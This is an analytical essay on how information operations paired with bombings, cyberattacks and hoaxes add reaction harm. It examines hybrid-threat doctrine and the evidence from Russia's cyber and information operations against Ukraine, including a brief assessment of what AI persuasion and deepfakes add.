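# Information operations paired with physical and cyber attacks: how public reaction adds to harm, and what AI persuasion could change

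## What does it mean to pair an information operation with an attack?

An information operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or do, using true, false or misleading messages, in support of an actor's aims. Armies, intelligence services, armed groups and sometimes individuals run them. They can run an operation alone, as in an election campaign, or pair it with a bombing, a cyberattack or the release of a pathogen so that the public's response adds to the attack's direct damage. Security officials count many such combinations among "hybrid threats", the coordinated use of several means such as sabotage, cyberattack and disinformation, usually below the level of open war.

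Researchers have reasonable evidence that people sometimes respond to attacks in ways that harm themselves. It is much harder to establish how much a hostile message adds to that response, and harder still to establish how much artificial intelligence (AI) adds to the message. These questions are easy to confuse, so the terms need careful definition.

### Terms

The military meaning of "information operation" is narrower than the everyday one. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023) defines the term as a "staff function", meaning the work a headquarters does to analyse, plan, assess and integrate activities aimed at an audience's will and understanding. The US military once used the term for a set of five capabilities, including electronic warfare and deception, and later for the combined use of such tools to disrupt an adversary's decisions. The Congressional Research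 Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that the Pentagon is now retiring the term. Neither the NATO nor the US usage covers a lone hoaxer, which is a good reason to keep the everyday sense.

An information operation in that sense can be entirely truthful. The Congressional Research Service points out that factual information sometimes serves an operation better than deception does, and the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* calls genuine information shared to cause harm "mal-information". An attacker who publishes real footage of the victims is running an information operation. An operation can also work without persuading anyone. NATO (2025) notes that some operations only spread contradictory claims until people give up on telling fact from fiction.

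Disinformation is false information that the sender knows to be false. Misinformation is any false information, whether or not the sender believes it, so it includes disinformation. The Council of Europe and NATO both use "misinformation" more narrowly, for falsehoods that people pass on without meaning harm. The narrower sense is useful for assigning blame, but the wider sense is better for measuring harm, because a useless antidote fails to protect the person who takes it even if the friend who recommended it was sincere.

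Direct harm is the deaths, injuries and losses that an attack or hazard itself causes, and reaction harm is those caused by how people and institutions respond. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer drew a similar distinction between "direct" and "indirect" damage. His *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) examined the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many Americans avoided flying and, on his account, drove instead. It compared fatal road crashes over those twelve months with the average for 1996 to 2000, corrected for a small excess already present earlier in 2001, and found 1,505 more than expected. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that comes to 1,595 deaths, compared with about 3,000 in the attacks themselves.

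Gigerenzer wrote that indirect damage "is not under the control of terrorists", because it depends on how citizens think and react. An information operation is an attempt to gain some control over that damage by influencing citizens.

### Three forms of pairing

Messages spread before an attack can make it more harmful. Suppose that somebody plans to release a bacterium and spends the preceding weeks spreading a story that the usual antibiotic is dangerous. The story does little visible damage until after the release, when exposed people decline the drug. An investigator who studies only the days after the release will miss the story's earlier spread.

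Messages can also accompany an attack or follow it. EEAS (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, describes drone incursions, sabotage and attacks on infrastructure in Poland, Romania, Lithuania and Estonia during 2025, and says that Russian information manipulation accompanied them "to manage public perception and test responses". This establishes that the two occurred together, but not that anybody in those countries acted differently as a result. The attackers and the people spreading the messages may also be different. Nearly half of the 540 information manipulation incidents that EEAS recorded worldwide that year were prompted by a particular event, often breaking news or an election, and an operator can exploit a disaster without having played any part in causing it.

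In the remaining form, the messages are about an attack that isn't real. Between mid-October and mid-November 2026, schools, airlines, broadcasters and other institutions across Europe received more than 8,000 false bomb threats, according to Reuters' *‘Death is near'* (2026). No bombs have been reported, but flights were diverted and thousands of pupils were sent home. French officials suspect foreign interference, but nobody has established who was responsible. Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, said it could be hostile states or "mythomaniacs", as quoted in King's *Hundreds of schools across Europe evacuated over bomb threats* (2026).

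A cyberattack can be used to spread false warnings of another attack. On the night of 1 November 2026, intruders broke into a Ukrainian air-raid app and, some hours later, the Russian emergency ministry's app, and sent false warnings of radiation, chemical weapons and nuclear strikes. According to CBS News' *Ukraine and Russia's emergency alert apps both hacked*, the Ukrainian alerts began at 10:47 p.m. and the air force denied them at 11:02. By then, some Kyiv residents had already worked out from Telegram channels that the alerts were false. Whether the episode counts as an "attack with messages" or a "hoax" depends on whether the break-in itself did damage.

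### How reaction does harm

Reaction harm reaches people by several routes, and a single event may open more than one of them.

- Flight and crowding: people leave a place or a means of transport for something more dangerous, as Gigerenzer's drivers did, or a crowd running from a shouted warning crushes those at a narrow exit.
- Overloaded hospitals: after a chemical leak, hundreds of frightened people with little or no exposure could fill an emergency department while a badly poisoned patient waits.
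- Refusal of protection: a family that believes a vaccine to be the real poison stays unvaccinated through an outbreak.
- Hoarding: households that buy three weeks of food in an afternoon leave nothing for the neighbours who come in the evening. (The fake Russian alerts told people to stock up for exactly that long, though CBS News reports no hoarding.)
- Withdrawal of money: depositors who hear that hackers have emptied a sound bank rush to take out their savings, and the bank runs short because they do.
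- Violence against a blamed group: a false claim about a bomber's religion sends a mob to a place of worship.
- Obstruction of responders: drivers who flee a rumoured second bomb block the road that the ambulances need.
- Lost trust in warnings: people whom a false alarm has fooled once may stay in bed for the next real one.

Some of these are overreactions and others are failures to react. An operation may work by frightening people or by reassuring them, and the same false story can do both, leading one person to flee by road and another to throw away a useful medicine. Deaths from refused treatment are harder to classify because the pathogen kills the patient, but they count as reaction harm if the patient would have survived with treatment.

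Institutions also react, and their choices can matter more than the public's mood. CBS News' *Schools in Italy, U.K. and Ireland get hoax bomb threats* reported that at least 6,300 Italian schools received a bomb threat on 11 November 2026. An early count by King found that around 300 Italian schools were evacuated. Police in Ireland judged much the same message "not credible" and did not advise any school to evacuate. When the first threat came in October, the principal of one Belfast primary school kept pupils indoors and searched room by room. After the November threat, his staff checked the grounds and let the children out to play. The wording of the threats changed little, but the disruption varied with the authority that received them and its experience of earlier hoaxes.

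The harm caused by avoiding an attacked form of transport also depends on what people can switch to. After bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for about two months, but road traffic also fell, and so did fatal road accidents. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) compares travel and accidents after the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people and injured 700, with predictions based on trends from other years. Underground journeys were 7.1% below the prediction and bicycle journeys 10.6% above it. Cyclist casualties exceeded the prediction by 214 in the second half of the year, while car casualties showed no detectable rise. People feared the attacked transport in all three countries, but few commuters into central London could realistically switch to driving.

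### Measuring what each part adds

Four quantities keep the parts separate. Call the direct harm D. Total harm, which is direct and reaction harm together, is H0 when the attack happens without an information operation, H1 when an operation goes with it, and H2 when the same operation has the help of AI. All four must be in the same unit and cover the same period. Three measures follow:

- The amplification factor is H/D, where H is the total harm in the case under discussion.
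- The operation's increment is H1 − H0.
- AI's increment is H2 − H1.

The figures below are invented, and the unit is deaths.

| | First invented case | Second invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct harm, D | 100 | 100 |
| Attack alone, H0 | 160 | 105 |
| With an information operation, H1 | 180 | 110 |
| With an AI-assisted operation, H2 | 190 | 150 |
| Amplification factor, H2/D | 1.9 | 1.5 |
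| Operation's increment, H1 − H0 | 20 | 5 |
| AI's increment, H2 − H1 | 10 | 40 |

In the first case, AI accounts for 10 of the 90 deaths beyond the direct toll. Another 20 come from the operation as people would have run it by hand, and the other 60 would have happened without any messages. A newspaper could truthfully report that the AI-assisted attack killed nearly twice as many people as the bomb did, but it would be wrong to blame AI for the difference. In the second case, AI adds four times as many deaths as in the first, even though the factor is lower.

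A high factor alone is therefore not evidence of disinformation. If Gigerenzer's estimate is right, the factor in deaths in the United States after September 11 was about 1.5, and his explanation involves no false message. People had seen the attacks, and they avoided flying. The factor also depends heavily on the size of D. An attack that kills one person and leads to nine further deaths has a factor of 10, whereas one that kills 1,000 and leads to 500 more has a factor of only 1.5. The factor can also be less than 1. For deaths in Madrid, where fatal road accidents fell, it may have been slightly less.

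H0 is itself an estimate, and sometimes disputed. According to Ayton and colleagues, Su and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the American road data for the last three months of 2001. Miles driven had risen by 2.9% on the year before, almost exactly the long-run average, and Su's team found no significant national increase in road deaths. They did find an increase in the Northeast, near the attacks, which they attributed to stress that made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving had risen by 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with the usual 9.9, and deaths rose where driving rose, regardless of distance from New York. The state figures seem to me the better evidence, since a stress effect centred on New York should have faded with distance. But if specialists can disagree about whether there was a national toll at all, nobody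 could detect in the statistics another thirty or forty deaths caused by an information operation.

The increments are also hard to estimate because any given attack happens only once. At most one of H0, H1 and H2 ever occurs, so researchers have to estimate the others from similar attacks, from places that the messages did not reach, or from experiments. To estimate AI's increment, they must also decide what "the same operation without AI" would have been. If the attackers had the staff to write and translate everything by hand, H1 may be close to H2. If they could not have mounted an operation at all without AI, H1 equals H0 and the whole increase is due to AI. Counting how often operators use AI does not measure that increment. EEAS found AI in 147 of the incidents it recorded for 2025, or 27%, up from 41 the year before, but it judged much of the material poor and its overall impact limited.

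Direct and added harm must also be measured in the same units. The London figure of 214 is for casualties, most of whom probably survived, so dividing it by the 52 deaths in the bombings would give a meaningless ratio. Combining deaths with financial losses is harder. Imagine an attack that kills 10 people and destroys €20 million of property, followed by a reaction that kills 2 more and costs €300 million in lost business. The factor is 1.2 for deaths and 16 for money. To combine them into one number, we have to choose a value in euros for each death. For the same event, the combined factor is about 5.4 at €5 million per death and about 3.7 at €10 million. The combined factor is meaningless unless that value is stated, and it is usually more informative to give the two figures separately.

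For a pure hoax, the factor is undefined because D is zero, but the increments can still be calculated. Without the message there would be no event, so H0 is also zero and every diverted flight and lost school day is attributable to the operation. What AI could add to such a hoax is less clear. The European threats of 2026 were generic texts sent in bulk, and Crosetto remarked that anyone with an email account could do the same. If a crude message is enough to empty a school, a better-written one would add little there, so AI's increment would have to come from reaching more schools or fooling those that had stopped reacting.

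## What does hybrid-threat doctrine say about combining the two?

European security planners mostly work from the idea that an adversary who combines several tools does more harm than the same tools would do separately. If a bombing alone would lead to 100 deaths and a false rumour alone to 10, the two together would have to lead to more than 110 to show this synergy. At exactly 110, the rumour would have added to the toll, but combining it with the bombing would not. Writers on hybrid threats have claimed since the 2000s that combining tools does this extra harm, though they may not have explained why.

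### From active measures to hybrid threats

Soviet intelligence services used the term "active measures" for covert political work abroad, such as forgeries, planted stories and front organisations. A related Soviet idea, "reflexive control", came from the mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre. The controller feeds an opponent chosen information until the opponent freely makes a decision that the controller prepared in advance. *The Landscape of Hybrid Threats* (Giannopoulos, Smith and Theocharidou, 2021) illustrates this with the fable of the rabbit who begs the fox not to throw him into the thorn bush, where he wants to go. M.D. Ionov, a Russian military writer, included shows of force among the methods, along with false information and surprise moves that rush the opponent into deciding. Reflexive control can therefore combine physical acts with messages, but the military versions target a commander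 or a government, and steering one decision-maker whom you have studied for years is a different task from steering the residents of a city after an explosion.

The word "hybrid" came from the West. William Nemeth applied it to the first Chechen war in 2002, and the American analyst Frank Hoffman popularised it, first in a 2005 article with James Mattis and then in *Conflict in the 21st Century* (2007). Hoffman was thinking mainly of armed groups such as Hezbollah, which mixed modern weapons with guerrilla methods. Messaging was a small part of this concept. According to *What is Hybrid Warfare?* (Reichborn-Kjennerud and Cullen, 2017), the only non-battlefield activities in one widespread early definition were terrorism and organised crime. By 2010, though, Hoffman was writing of "synergistic effects in the physical and psychological dimensions of conflict" (quoted in Giannopoulos and colleagues).

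After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, officials began applying the term to the conduct of states, and its meaning shifted. Reichborn-Kjennerud and Cullen identify the main change as the deliberate use of ambiguity, in which a state acts in ways that its opponent finds hard to detect, attribute or call an act of force. The European Union issued policy papers on hybrid threats in 2016 and 2018. NATO describes such threats as a mix of military and non-military, open and covert means, including disinformation and cyberattacks, that blurs the line between war and peace and sows doubt in the target population. By 2025 the alliance was recording incidents in a classified database, according to the Czech television report *Reportéři EBU zmapovali ruské hybridní útoky v Evropě* (ČT24). James Appathurai, the NATO official responsible for hybrid threats, told its reporters that these attacks are aimed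 above all at society as a whole.

The definitions have also become looser. In the 2021 model, "hybrid is always a combination of tools". *Hybrid threats as a concept*, from Hybrid CoE, the Helsinki centre that helped to write that model, now describes harmful activities carried out through a variety of means, "often combined". Under this wording a single cyberattack can qualify, so the label no longer guarantees that there was any pairing.

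### The European model

Giannopoulos and colleagues wrote their model for Hybrid CoE and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It starts with an actor, either a state or an armed group, that cannot reach its strategic objectives openly. The actor picks from forty tools, ranging from sabotage and airspace violations to foreign investment and the corruption of officials. Each tool exploits or creates a weakness in one or more of thirteen "domains" of national life: infrastructure, cyber, space, economy, defence, culture, society, public administration, law, intelligence, diplomacy, politics and information.

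Hybrid-threat activity can pass through three phases. During "priming", the actor prepares the ground and hopes the target will make harmful choices on its own. During "destabilisation", it runs campaigns with a specific aim, and agitation that began online may turn into protests or riots. During "coercion", it uses force, and the hybrid threat becomes hybrid war. An actor can stop at any phase or return to an earlier one.

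Suppose a government wants its neighbour to stop arming a third country. For a year it spreads stories that the neighbour's electricity company is corrupt. Then its agents burn down a substation, and it claims through its media channels that the company is hiding the extent of the damage. The fire affects the infrastructure domain, and the stories affect the information and social domains. If customers stop believing the company's safety instructions, the effect has cascaded from one domain to another. If ministers then move money from arms to the grid, the attacker has achieved its objective in a domain it did not attack.

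The Joint Research Centre's *Hybrid threats* (2023) places the same thirteen domains in the "comprehensive resilience ecosystem" (CORE), a diagram of a whole democratic society. Seven foundations of democracy, including the rule of law, civil liberties and stability, are at the centre. Around them are three "spaces" (civic life, governance and services), each with local, national and international layers. Each domain can shield society if it is well prepared, or give attackers a way in if it is neglected. Analysts can mark on the diagram where an attack lands, how intense it is and where its effects spread.

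The 2023 model's main addition is that a defensive measure that strengthens one part of a society may weaken another, because the parts depend on each other. For example, a rule that only one ministry may speak during a blackout might limit rumours but also delay the warnings that hospitals need.

### Mechanism or assertion?

Neither version contains a rule for working out the combined effect of two tools. The 2021 list covers each tool separately, giving the domains it can affect. Physical operations against infrastructure and disinformation campaigns share four domains: information, society, cyber and public administration. The list therefore shows which domains a fire and a false story might both affect, but not whether their effects would reinforce each other, simply add up, or weaken each other.

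Giannopoulos and colleagues do not estimate effects, and they call for more work on cascades, some of which they think could surprise or even hurt the attacker. They checked the model against three case studies, but these are classified, so outside readers cannot judge how well it did. The Joint Research Centre later wrote that attackers combine elements to overload even well-prepared systems, with "unpredictable, negative consequences". If so, planners cannot use the model to decide which combination is most dangerous.

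The literature describes some mechanisms for combining tools, but they mostly don't explain how the combination would add to harm. Reichborn-Kjennerud and Cullen distinguish "vertical" escalation, using one instrument more intensely, from "horizontal" escalation, using several in coordination. A sharp rise in military pressure may provoke a response, while smaller rises in military, economic and informational pressure could have the same impact without crossing the opponent's threshold for responding. This explains well why an attacker would want to combine tools, but the benefit is that the attacker avoids retaliation, and the number of people hurt need not change.

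The concept of ambiguity comes closer to explaining how messages can add to the harm from an attack. If a misleading message leaves officials unsure whether a fire was an accident, they may hesitate, and the delay can lead to more deaths. Researchers could test this by comparing response times in disputed and undisputed incidents. But Reichborn-Kjennerud and Cullen apply the idea to governments deciding whether and how to answer an aggressor, not to ambulance crews or frightened residents.

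The account of priming rests partly on the idea from social psychology that a cue can shift a person's later judgements without the person noticing. Giannopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists still disagree widely about these effects. Even a solid laboratory effect would be far from showing that priming could lead someone to refuse an antidote.

In one pairing that investigators have traced in detail, the physical attack seems to have helped the message rather than the reverse. In May 2024 a fire broke out at a building-supplies warehouse in Warsaw, and another warehouse burned a week later. Footage appeared on a pro-war Russian Telegram channel, which blamed Ukrainian nationalists. Polish police traced the arson to a young Colombian acting for Russia, according to BNT's *По стъпките на руските саботажи*, a Bulgarian television report, and he later received an eight-year sentence.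 A Polish official said the Russians wanted the flames filmed at night, when it is hard to see what is burning. The fire supplied pictures for the message, and the darkness meant a modest target could pass for an important one. An arson conviction cannot show whether viewers then turned on Ukrainians in Poland, which is what we would need to know to assess reaction harm.

### Is the concept too broad?

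Critics of the "hybrid" label have a good case. Mikael Wigell of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, quoted by Giannopoulos and colleagues, reports that many scholars find it imprecise or misleading and think it conveys little new. Adding the word "warfare" also risks militarising ordinary politics. Reichborn-Kjennerud and Cullen add the complaints that "hybrid warfare" is a catch-all and that writers have stretched it until it means much the same as grand strategy. They accept that much of this criticism is valid.

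The economic tools in the model are the normal instruments of international economic policy, and Giannopoulos and colleagues admit that it is very hard to tell whether a given use of them belongs to a hybrid threat. Moscow has called the war in Ukraine a "hybrid war" by the West against Russia, according to *«Ο πόλεμος που διεξάγεται στις σκιές»*, a report by the Greek broadcaster ERT News.

A broad concept also makes people more likely to connect unrelated events. According to ERT News and ČT24, journalists from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published an investigation in 2025 of nearly 80 incidents that authorities or the press had linked to Russia. Ten had a proven link, 17 had led to charges and 34 were still under investigation. In the other 16, the link was no longer supported or the event had a different cause. These 16 included a train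 derailment in Sweden and a break-in at a Finnish waterworks.

Of the 26 cases settled either way, 16 were false alarms. That proportion probably overstates the problem, since investigators can often establish that an event was an accident faster than they can prove a foreign state was involved. Still, people who hear of a "hybrid attack" are sometimes reacting to a coincidence. Any harm that follows then comes from officials or journalists applying the label, since there was no hostile operation.

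Defenders reply that the concept is broad because the adversary deliberately works across the boundaries between police, army and regulators. The Warsaw arson case supports them. According to BNT, the arsonist's recruiter, who called himself "Dios", also sent a man to photograph industrial sites in Romania and organised an attack on a military-equipment plant in Lithuania. Investigators would not have found that network by treating each case as a local crime. The network shows that physical operations in several countries were coordinated, but linking those operations to particular messages requires separate proof, such as the plan to film the Warsaw flames.

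Another defence is that the physical damage hardly matters. *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, quotes RUSI researcher Kinga Redlowska as saying that "even failed or low-impact attacks" serve Russia by creating fear, draining security resources and testing responses. Police budgets and staffing records could confirm the drain on resources, but confirming the fear would require evidence about the public, which the quotation doesn't provide. If failed attacks also count as successes, no outcome can be evidence against the claim until somebody measures the fear.

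### What incident counts measure

The best-known European count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, 41 more than the previous edition. Only 12 of the 41 happened after the middle of 2025. The other 29 were older cases that came to light late, often because an investigation had just finished. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, presented all 41 as the record of the last five months and reported that the campaign had accelerated significantly. ICCT concluded that the campaign "has not abated" and expects the recent figures to rise as more cases emerge, so a growing total reflects the progress of police work as well as the pace of sabotage.

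The standard of proof matters even more. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. *Taikinys nr. 1*, from the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt, relays a tally of 328 incidents across Europe in the twelve months to September 2026, up from 207 the year before. These figures can't be compared directly. The tallies also count each incident as one, whatever its size. ICCT's examples include both an explosion on a Polish railway line that a train narrowly escaped and a man sticking posters on the Arc de Triomphe.

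In October 2026 the EBU's journalists published a map of hundreds of incidents in 17 countries between 1 April and 15 October. According to *Avrupa'yı korkutan harita! Yüzlerce olay incelendi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet, the map covers physical incidents and leaves out cyberattacks, influence operations and the work of trained spies. It therefore omits the information side of any combined operation. An event also had to be publicly regarded as a hybrid attack and linked to Russia by officials or the media, so the total would rise if ministers simply used the term more freely. The journalists stress that the map is not an official count.

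The map includes drone attacks on merchant ships off Romania and Bulgaria, which had killed at least two sailors by early October and left ten or more others missing and presumed dead, according to BNT's *Саботаж, дронове и нарушения на въздушното пространство*. It also shows suspicious drone flights that hurt nobody. It does not cover the December 2025 cyberattack on Polish wind and solar farms and a heat-and-power plant, because of both the attack's date and its type. That attack did not interrupt electricity or heat supplies, so any wider harm to the public would have had to come through fear or lost trust, which a tally of incidents does not record.

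Such a list could be used to estimate how much an operation adds to the harm only if its compilers recorded what people near each incident did afterwards, such as whether they kept their children at home. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that attackers carried out 89 of ICCT's first 110 operations and that security services foiled the other 21. Sorting incidents this way is no substitute for recording how people reacted, because a foiled plot that leads the evening news may frighten far more people than a completed one that the police take for an electrical fault.

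## What did Russia's cyber and information operations add to its war on Ukraine?

Russia seized Crimea in 2014, backed an armed revolt in the eastern Donbas region that spring, and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Throughout, Russian hackers attacked Ukrainian networks while Russian media and covert groups tried to sway Ukrainian opinion. If pairing an attack with a message reliably makes the public's reaction worse, there should be evidence of it in Ukraine by now. Researchers have found only a few small signs, but they have mostly measured other things.

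### From Crimea to Kyivstar

Russia first paired physical attacks with information operations against Ukraine during its takeover of Crimea. At the end of February 2014, as unmarked Russian troops took over the peninsula, the telephone company Ukrtelecom reported that intruders had seized some of its exchanges there and that damaged cables had cut phone and internet links with the mainland. Russian channels soon replaced Ukrainian ones on local television and broadcast the message that Russia was protecting Crimeans from fascists in Kyiv, presumably to get people to acquiesce. Russia's local proxies then organised a referendum on secession before Ukraine could react, according to *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) by Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich. But soldiers already controlled the streets, and nobody knows how many Crimeans would have acted differently with working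 phones. Maschmeyer found no evidence that hacking contributed to the takeover.

Hackers disabled the computers of Ukraine's Central Election Commission on 21 May 2014, four days before a presidential election. A group called CyberBerkut, which Maschmeyer identifies as a front for Russian military intelligence, boasted that it had destroyed the network and claimed that the United States controlled the vote. The attack was obviously meant to make voters doubt the result. The commission restored its systems from backups within about 20 hours, the count went ahead, and the result was not seriously in doubt.

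On 23 December 2015, hackers disconnected about thirty electricity substations in western Ukraine, leaving 230,000 people without power, and flooded the power companies' support lines with calls. The calls carried no message, but they delayed the repairs and left customers who couldn't get through guessing what had happened. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. According to Maschmeyer, Western media called the outage an "act of cyberwar", but only a few local Ukrainian outlets covered it, none of them on the front page. A second attack cut power to part of Kyiv just before midnight on 17 December 2016. A Ukrainian official speculated to Maschmeyer that its main purpose was psychological. If so, it was poorly timed, because most people were asleep and power returned in 75 minutes.

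The costliest operation used a different kind of false message, a fake ransom demand. In June 2017, hackers spread NotPetya, which destroyed the data on infected computers and displayed a demand for payment, although paying could not have recovered anything. According to Maschmeyer, it disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, reached 65 countries and reduced Ukraine's GDP for the year by about 0.5%. The ransom demand disguised the attack, but the losses seem to have come from the destroyed data, not from public alarm.

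The messages became more direct in the weeks before the full invasion. On 14 January 2022, hackers defaced the Ukrainian foreign ministry's website with a warning to "be afraid and expect the worst", quoted in *Silicon Shadow* (2025). The text also claimed that Ukrainians' personal data had been made public, which officials denied. At about the same time, Microsoft found destructive software on computers belonging to the government and other organisations. Together, the two were evidently meant to convince people that the state could not protect its secrets or its computers, but no public disorder followed.

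On 15 February, a flood of internet traffic disrupted the online services of two large banks, PrivatBank and Oschadbank, and the defence ministry's website. Some Ukrainians also received text messages saying that cash machines had stopped working, which the police said was false. This was probably the best-designed pairing, because somebody who gets such a text and then finds that the banking app won't open has good reason to believe it. The attackers presumably hoped to start a bank run, but none followed. Ukrainians queued at cash machines nine days later because Russia had invaded.

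An hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February, Russian military intelligence hackers disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their internet service, according to *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022). No message came with the attack, and the main target was almost certainly the Ukrainian military. Analysts dispute how much the attack affected the military. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications", but later said that the army had used Viasat only as a backup and that its landlines had kept working. Bateman still thinks the outage may have worsened communications for commanders near Kyiv, who were already losing contact because of Russian jamming. Any effect on the public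 would be even harder to find, because missiles were landing across the country that day.

On 16 March 2022, hackers used the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 to post a deepfake video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, and ran a similar text across the channel's broadcast. This is the only operation in the series with an obvious AI component. The government had warned people about such a fake two weeks earlier, and Zelensky answered with a genuine video the same day. No unit is known to have laid down its arms because of the deepfake. AI therefore probably added almost nothing to the operation's effect, though a clumsy fake from 2022 is weak evidence of what a good one could do now.

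On 12 December 2023, an attack shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. Service took days to return fully, and some places lost their air-raid warnings. (In November 2026, hacked alert apps sent out false warnings instead.) A group called Solntsepyok claimed responsibility on Telegram. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers wanted to deal a psychological blow as well as gather intelligence. Customers queued to buy SIM cards from rival operators, which is the clearest public reaction in the series. This was sensible because they needed working phones, and they would have bought the cards even if nobody had claimed the attack on Telegram.

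### Did hacking and fighting move together?

The most careful statistical test of coordination covers the early part of the war. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, collected reports of 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 violent events from 2013 to early 2016, keeping only those that more than one source had reported. They turned these into four daily counts: violence by government forces, violence by pro-Russian rebels, and cyberattacks by each side. Their model, a vector autoregression, predicts each day's counts from those of earlier days:

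Y(t) = B₁Y(t−1) + … + BₚY(t−p) + GX(t) + μ₀ + μ₁t + e(t)

Y(t) holds the four counts for day t, and p is the number of earlier days the model uses. X(t) marks elections, ceasefires and holidays, which might affect both hacking and fighting. The μ terms allow for a constant level and a steady trend, and e(t) is whatever the model can't predict. If a burst of hacking tends to increase or reduce fighting over the next few days, the entries in B that link the two should differ from zero.

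During the most intense period, May 2014 to February 2015, violence by each side clearly predicted violence by the other, but cyberattacks predicted neither side's violence. The p-values for the four possible links between cyberattacks and violence ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, so chance could plausibly explain any of them. After 30 days, unexpected changes in government operations accounted for 12% of the variation in rebel violence, while unexpected changes in either side's hacking accounted for at most 2% of the variation in either side's violence. Some checks with weekly data showed links between hacking and fighting, but the result from daily data held up under many variations of the analysis. It also held for Syria, where Kostyuk and Zhukov compared 682 cyberattacks with 9,282 acts of violence.

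A pro-Kyiv volunteer group, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out 1,392 of the 1,841 cyberattacks in the Ukraine conflict, which leaves at most 449 as evidence about Russian hackers. Most of the attacks were also minor, such as blocked websites and hacked security cameras.

A bigger limitation for our purposes is that Kostyuk and Zhukov measured what soldiers did and deliberately left out effects on public opinion. In Defense One (2022), Kostyuk and the political scientist Erik Gartzke wrote that ordinary Ukrainians were the main target of Russia's digital campaign, and that its operations had sought to "sow panic and fear". If they are right, Kostyuk and Zhukov's 2017 study tested for battlefield effects from a campaign aimed mostly at civilians.

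### Slow attacks and quick messages

Hacking often disappoints the people who order it. Maschmeyer argues that this is because hackers face a "trilemma" between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one tends to worsen the others. The trilemma arises because they have to get into somebody else's system, learn how it works and stay hidden, all of which takes time and can go wrong.

His evidence is five Russian operations between 2014 and 2017. The hackers prepared the attack on the election commission in about three months but overlooked the backups. They spent 19 months on the 2015 power outage and 31 months on the 2016 one. The 2016 attack could in theory have damaged equipment permanently, but the hackers entered the wrong network addresses. NotPetya took only six months and did enormous damage, but it spread out of control and hit companies in Russia too. The hackers spent a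 year on its successor, BadRabbit, and made its spread easier to control. It reached about 200 targets, most of them in Russia.

Healey objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that this account leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer answered in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations tend to become less effective the more important and urgent the goal is. The five cases fit his theory, but the theory is easy to fit because almost any operation will fall short on at least one of its three properties. Five cases are also too few to show that success on one property caused failure on another.

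Even if the trade-off holds only loosely, it makes pairing messages with cyber attacks harder. Somebody can write a false text about a blackout in a few minutes, but the blackout that would make people believe it may take a year and a half to prepare and may then fail. Writing the text faster or better doesn't shorten that preparation. The exception is flooding a website with traffic to block it, which Kostyuk and Zhukov note needs much less lead time. The attack on the banks in February 2022 used this method. Attackers can easily time such an attack to match a message, but it does little damage and is soon over.

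### Claims of coordination after 2022

Microsoft, which helped to defend Ukrainian networks, reported that Russia had several times combined cyberattacks with conventional weapons against the same targets. On 2 March 2022, for example, Russian hackers were moving through a nuclear power company's network, and the next day troops attacked and occupied its largest plant. In another case, hackers broke into a government network in Vinnytsia two days before cruise missiles hit the city's airport. Bateman calls these examples "inapt" because neither intrusion seems to have disabled anything. The hackers may have been gathering intelligence, or their attacks may have failed. There were also so many intrusions and missile strikes that some were bound to fall close together by chance. Bateman's stronger evidence of coordination comes from the opening day of the invasion, because lining up the Viasat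 attack and a wave of data-destroying software with the ground assault must have taken considerable planning.

By Microsoft's count, destructive cyberattacks hit 22 organisations in the first week of the war, then about three a week for the next five weeks, and one a week by mid-April. Bateman thinks the first attacks may have added to the general chaos, but that later ones did negligible damage. In April 2022, hackers tried and failed to cut off power to what Zhora estimated as 1.5 to 2 million people. In November, after a spate of physical strikes on power supplies, Zelensky said that 4.5 million were without electricity. Bateman also found that Russian hackers gave "only minimal known support" to influence operations. This is his closest finding on the pairing of attacks with messages, and it suggests that Russia seldom tried it.

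*Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares 47 incidents between November 2021 and May 2022 with Russian operations against Ukraine from 2000 to 2020. Incidents became 75% more frequent but less severe on average, and the mix of targets did not change significantly. Military bodies made up 8.5% of targets in the later period, compared with 11% before. CSIS concludes that the data do not support claims of significant coordination with conventional forces. But those percentages amount to four incidents out of 47 and about three out of 28, so only a very large shift would have been statistically significant. CSIS also compared types of target, and hackers could hit the same types as before while timing their attacks to match the army's.

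Two NATO intelligence officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, disagreed with the sceptics, writing in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's "biggest military success to date" in the war. ECCRI's *The Cyber Dimensions of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2023) says that later reporting has weakened the early scepticism, and describes Russian operations as unprecedented in scale. But a large number of operations can have a small effect, and none of these claims is about how civilians reacted. CNA (2023), a US research organisation, found that after more than a year and a half of fighting, experts still had no clear consensus on how to assess the evidence.

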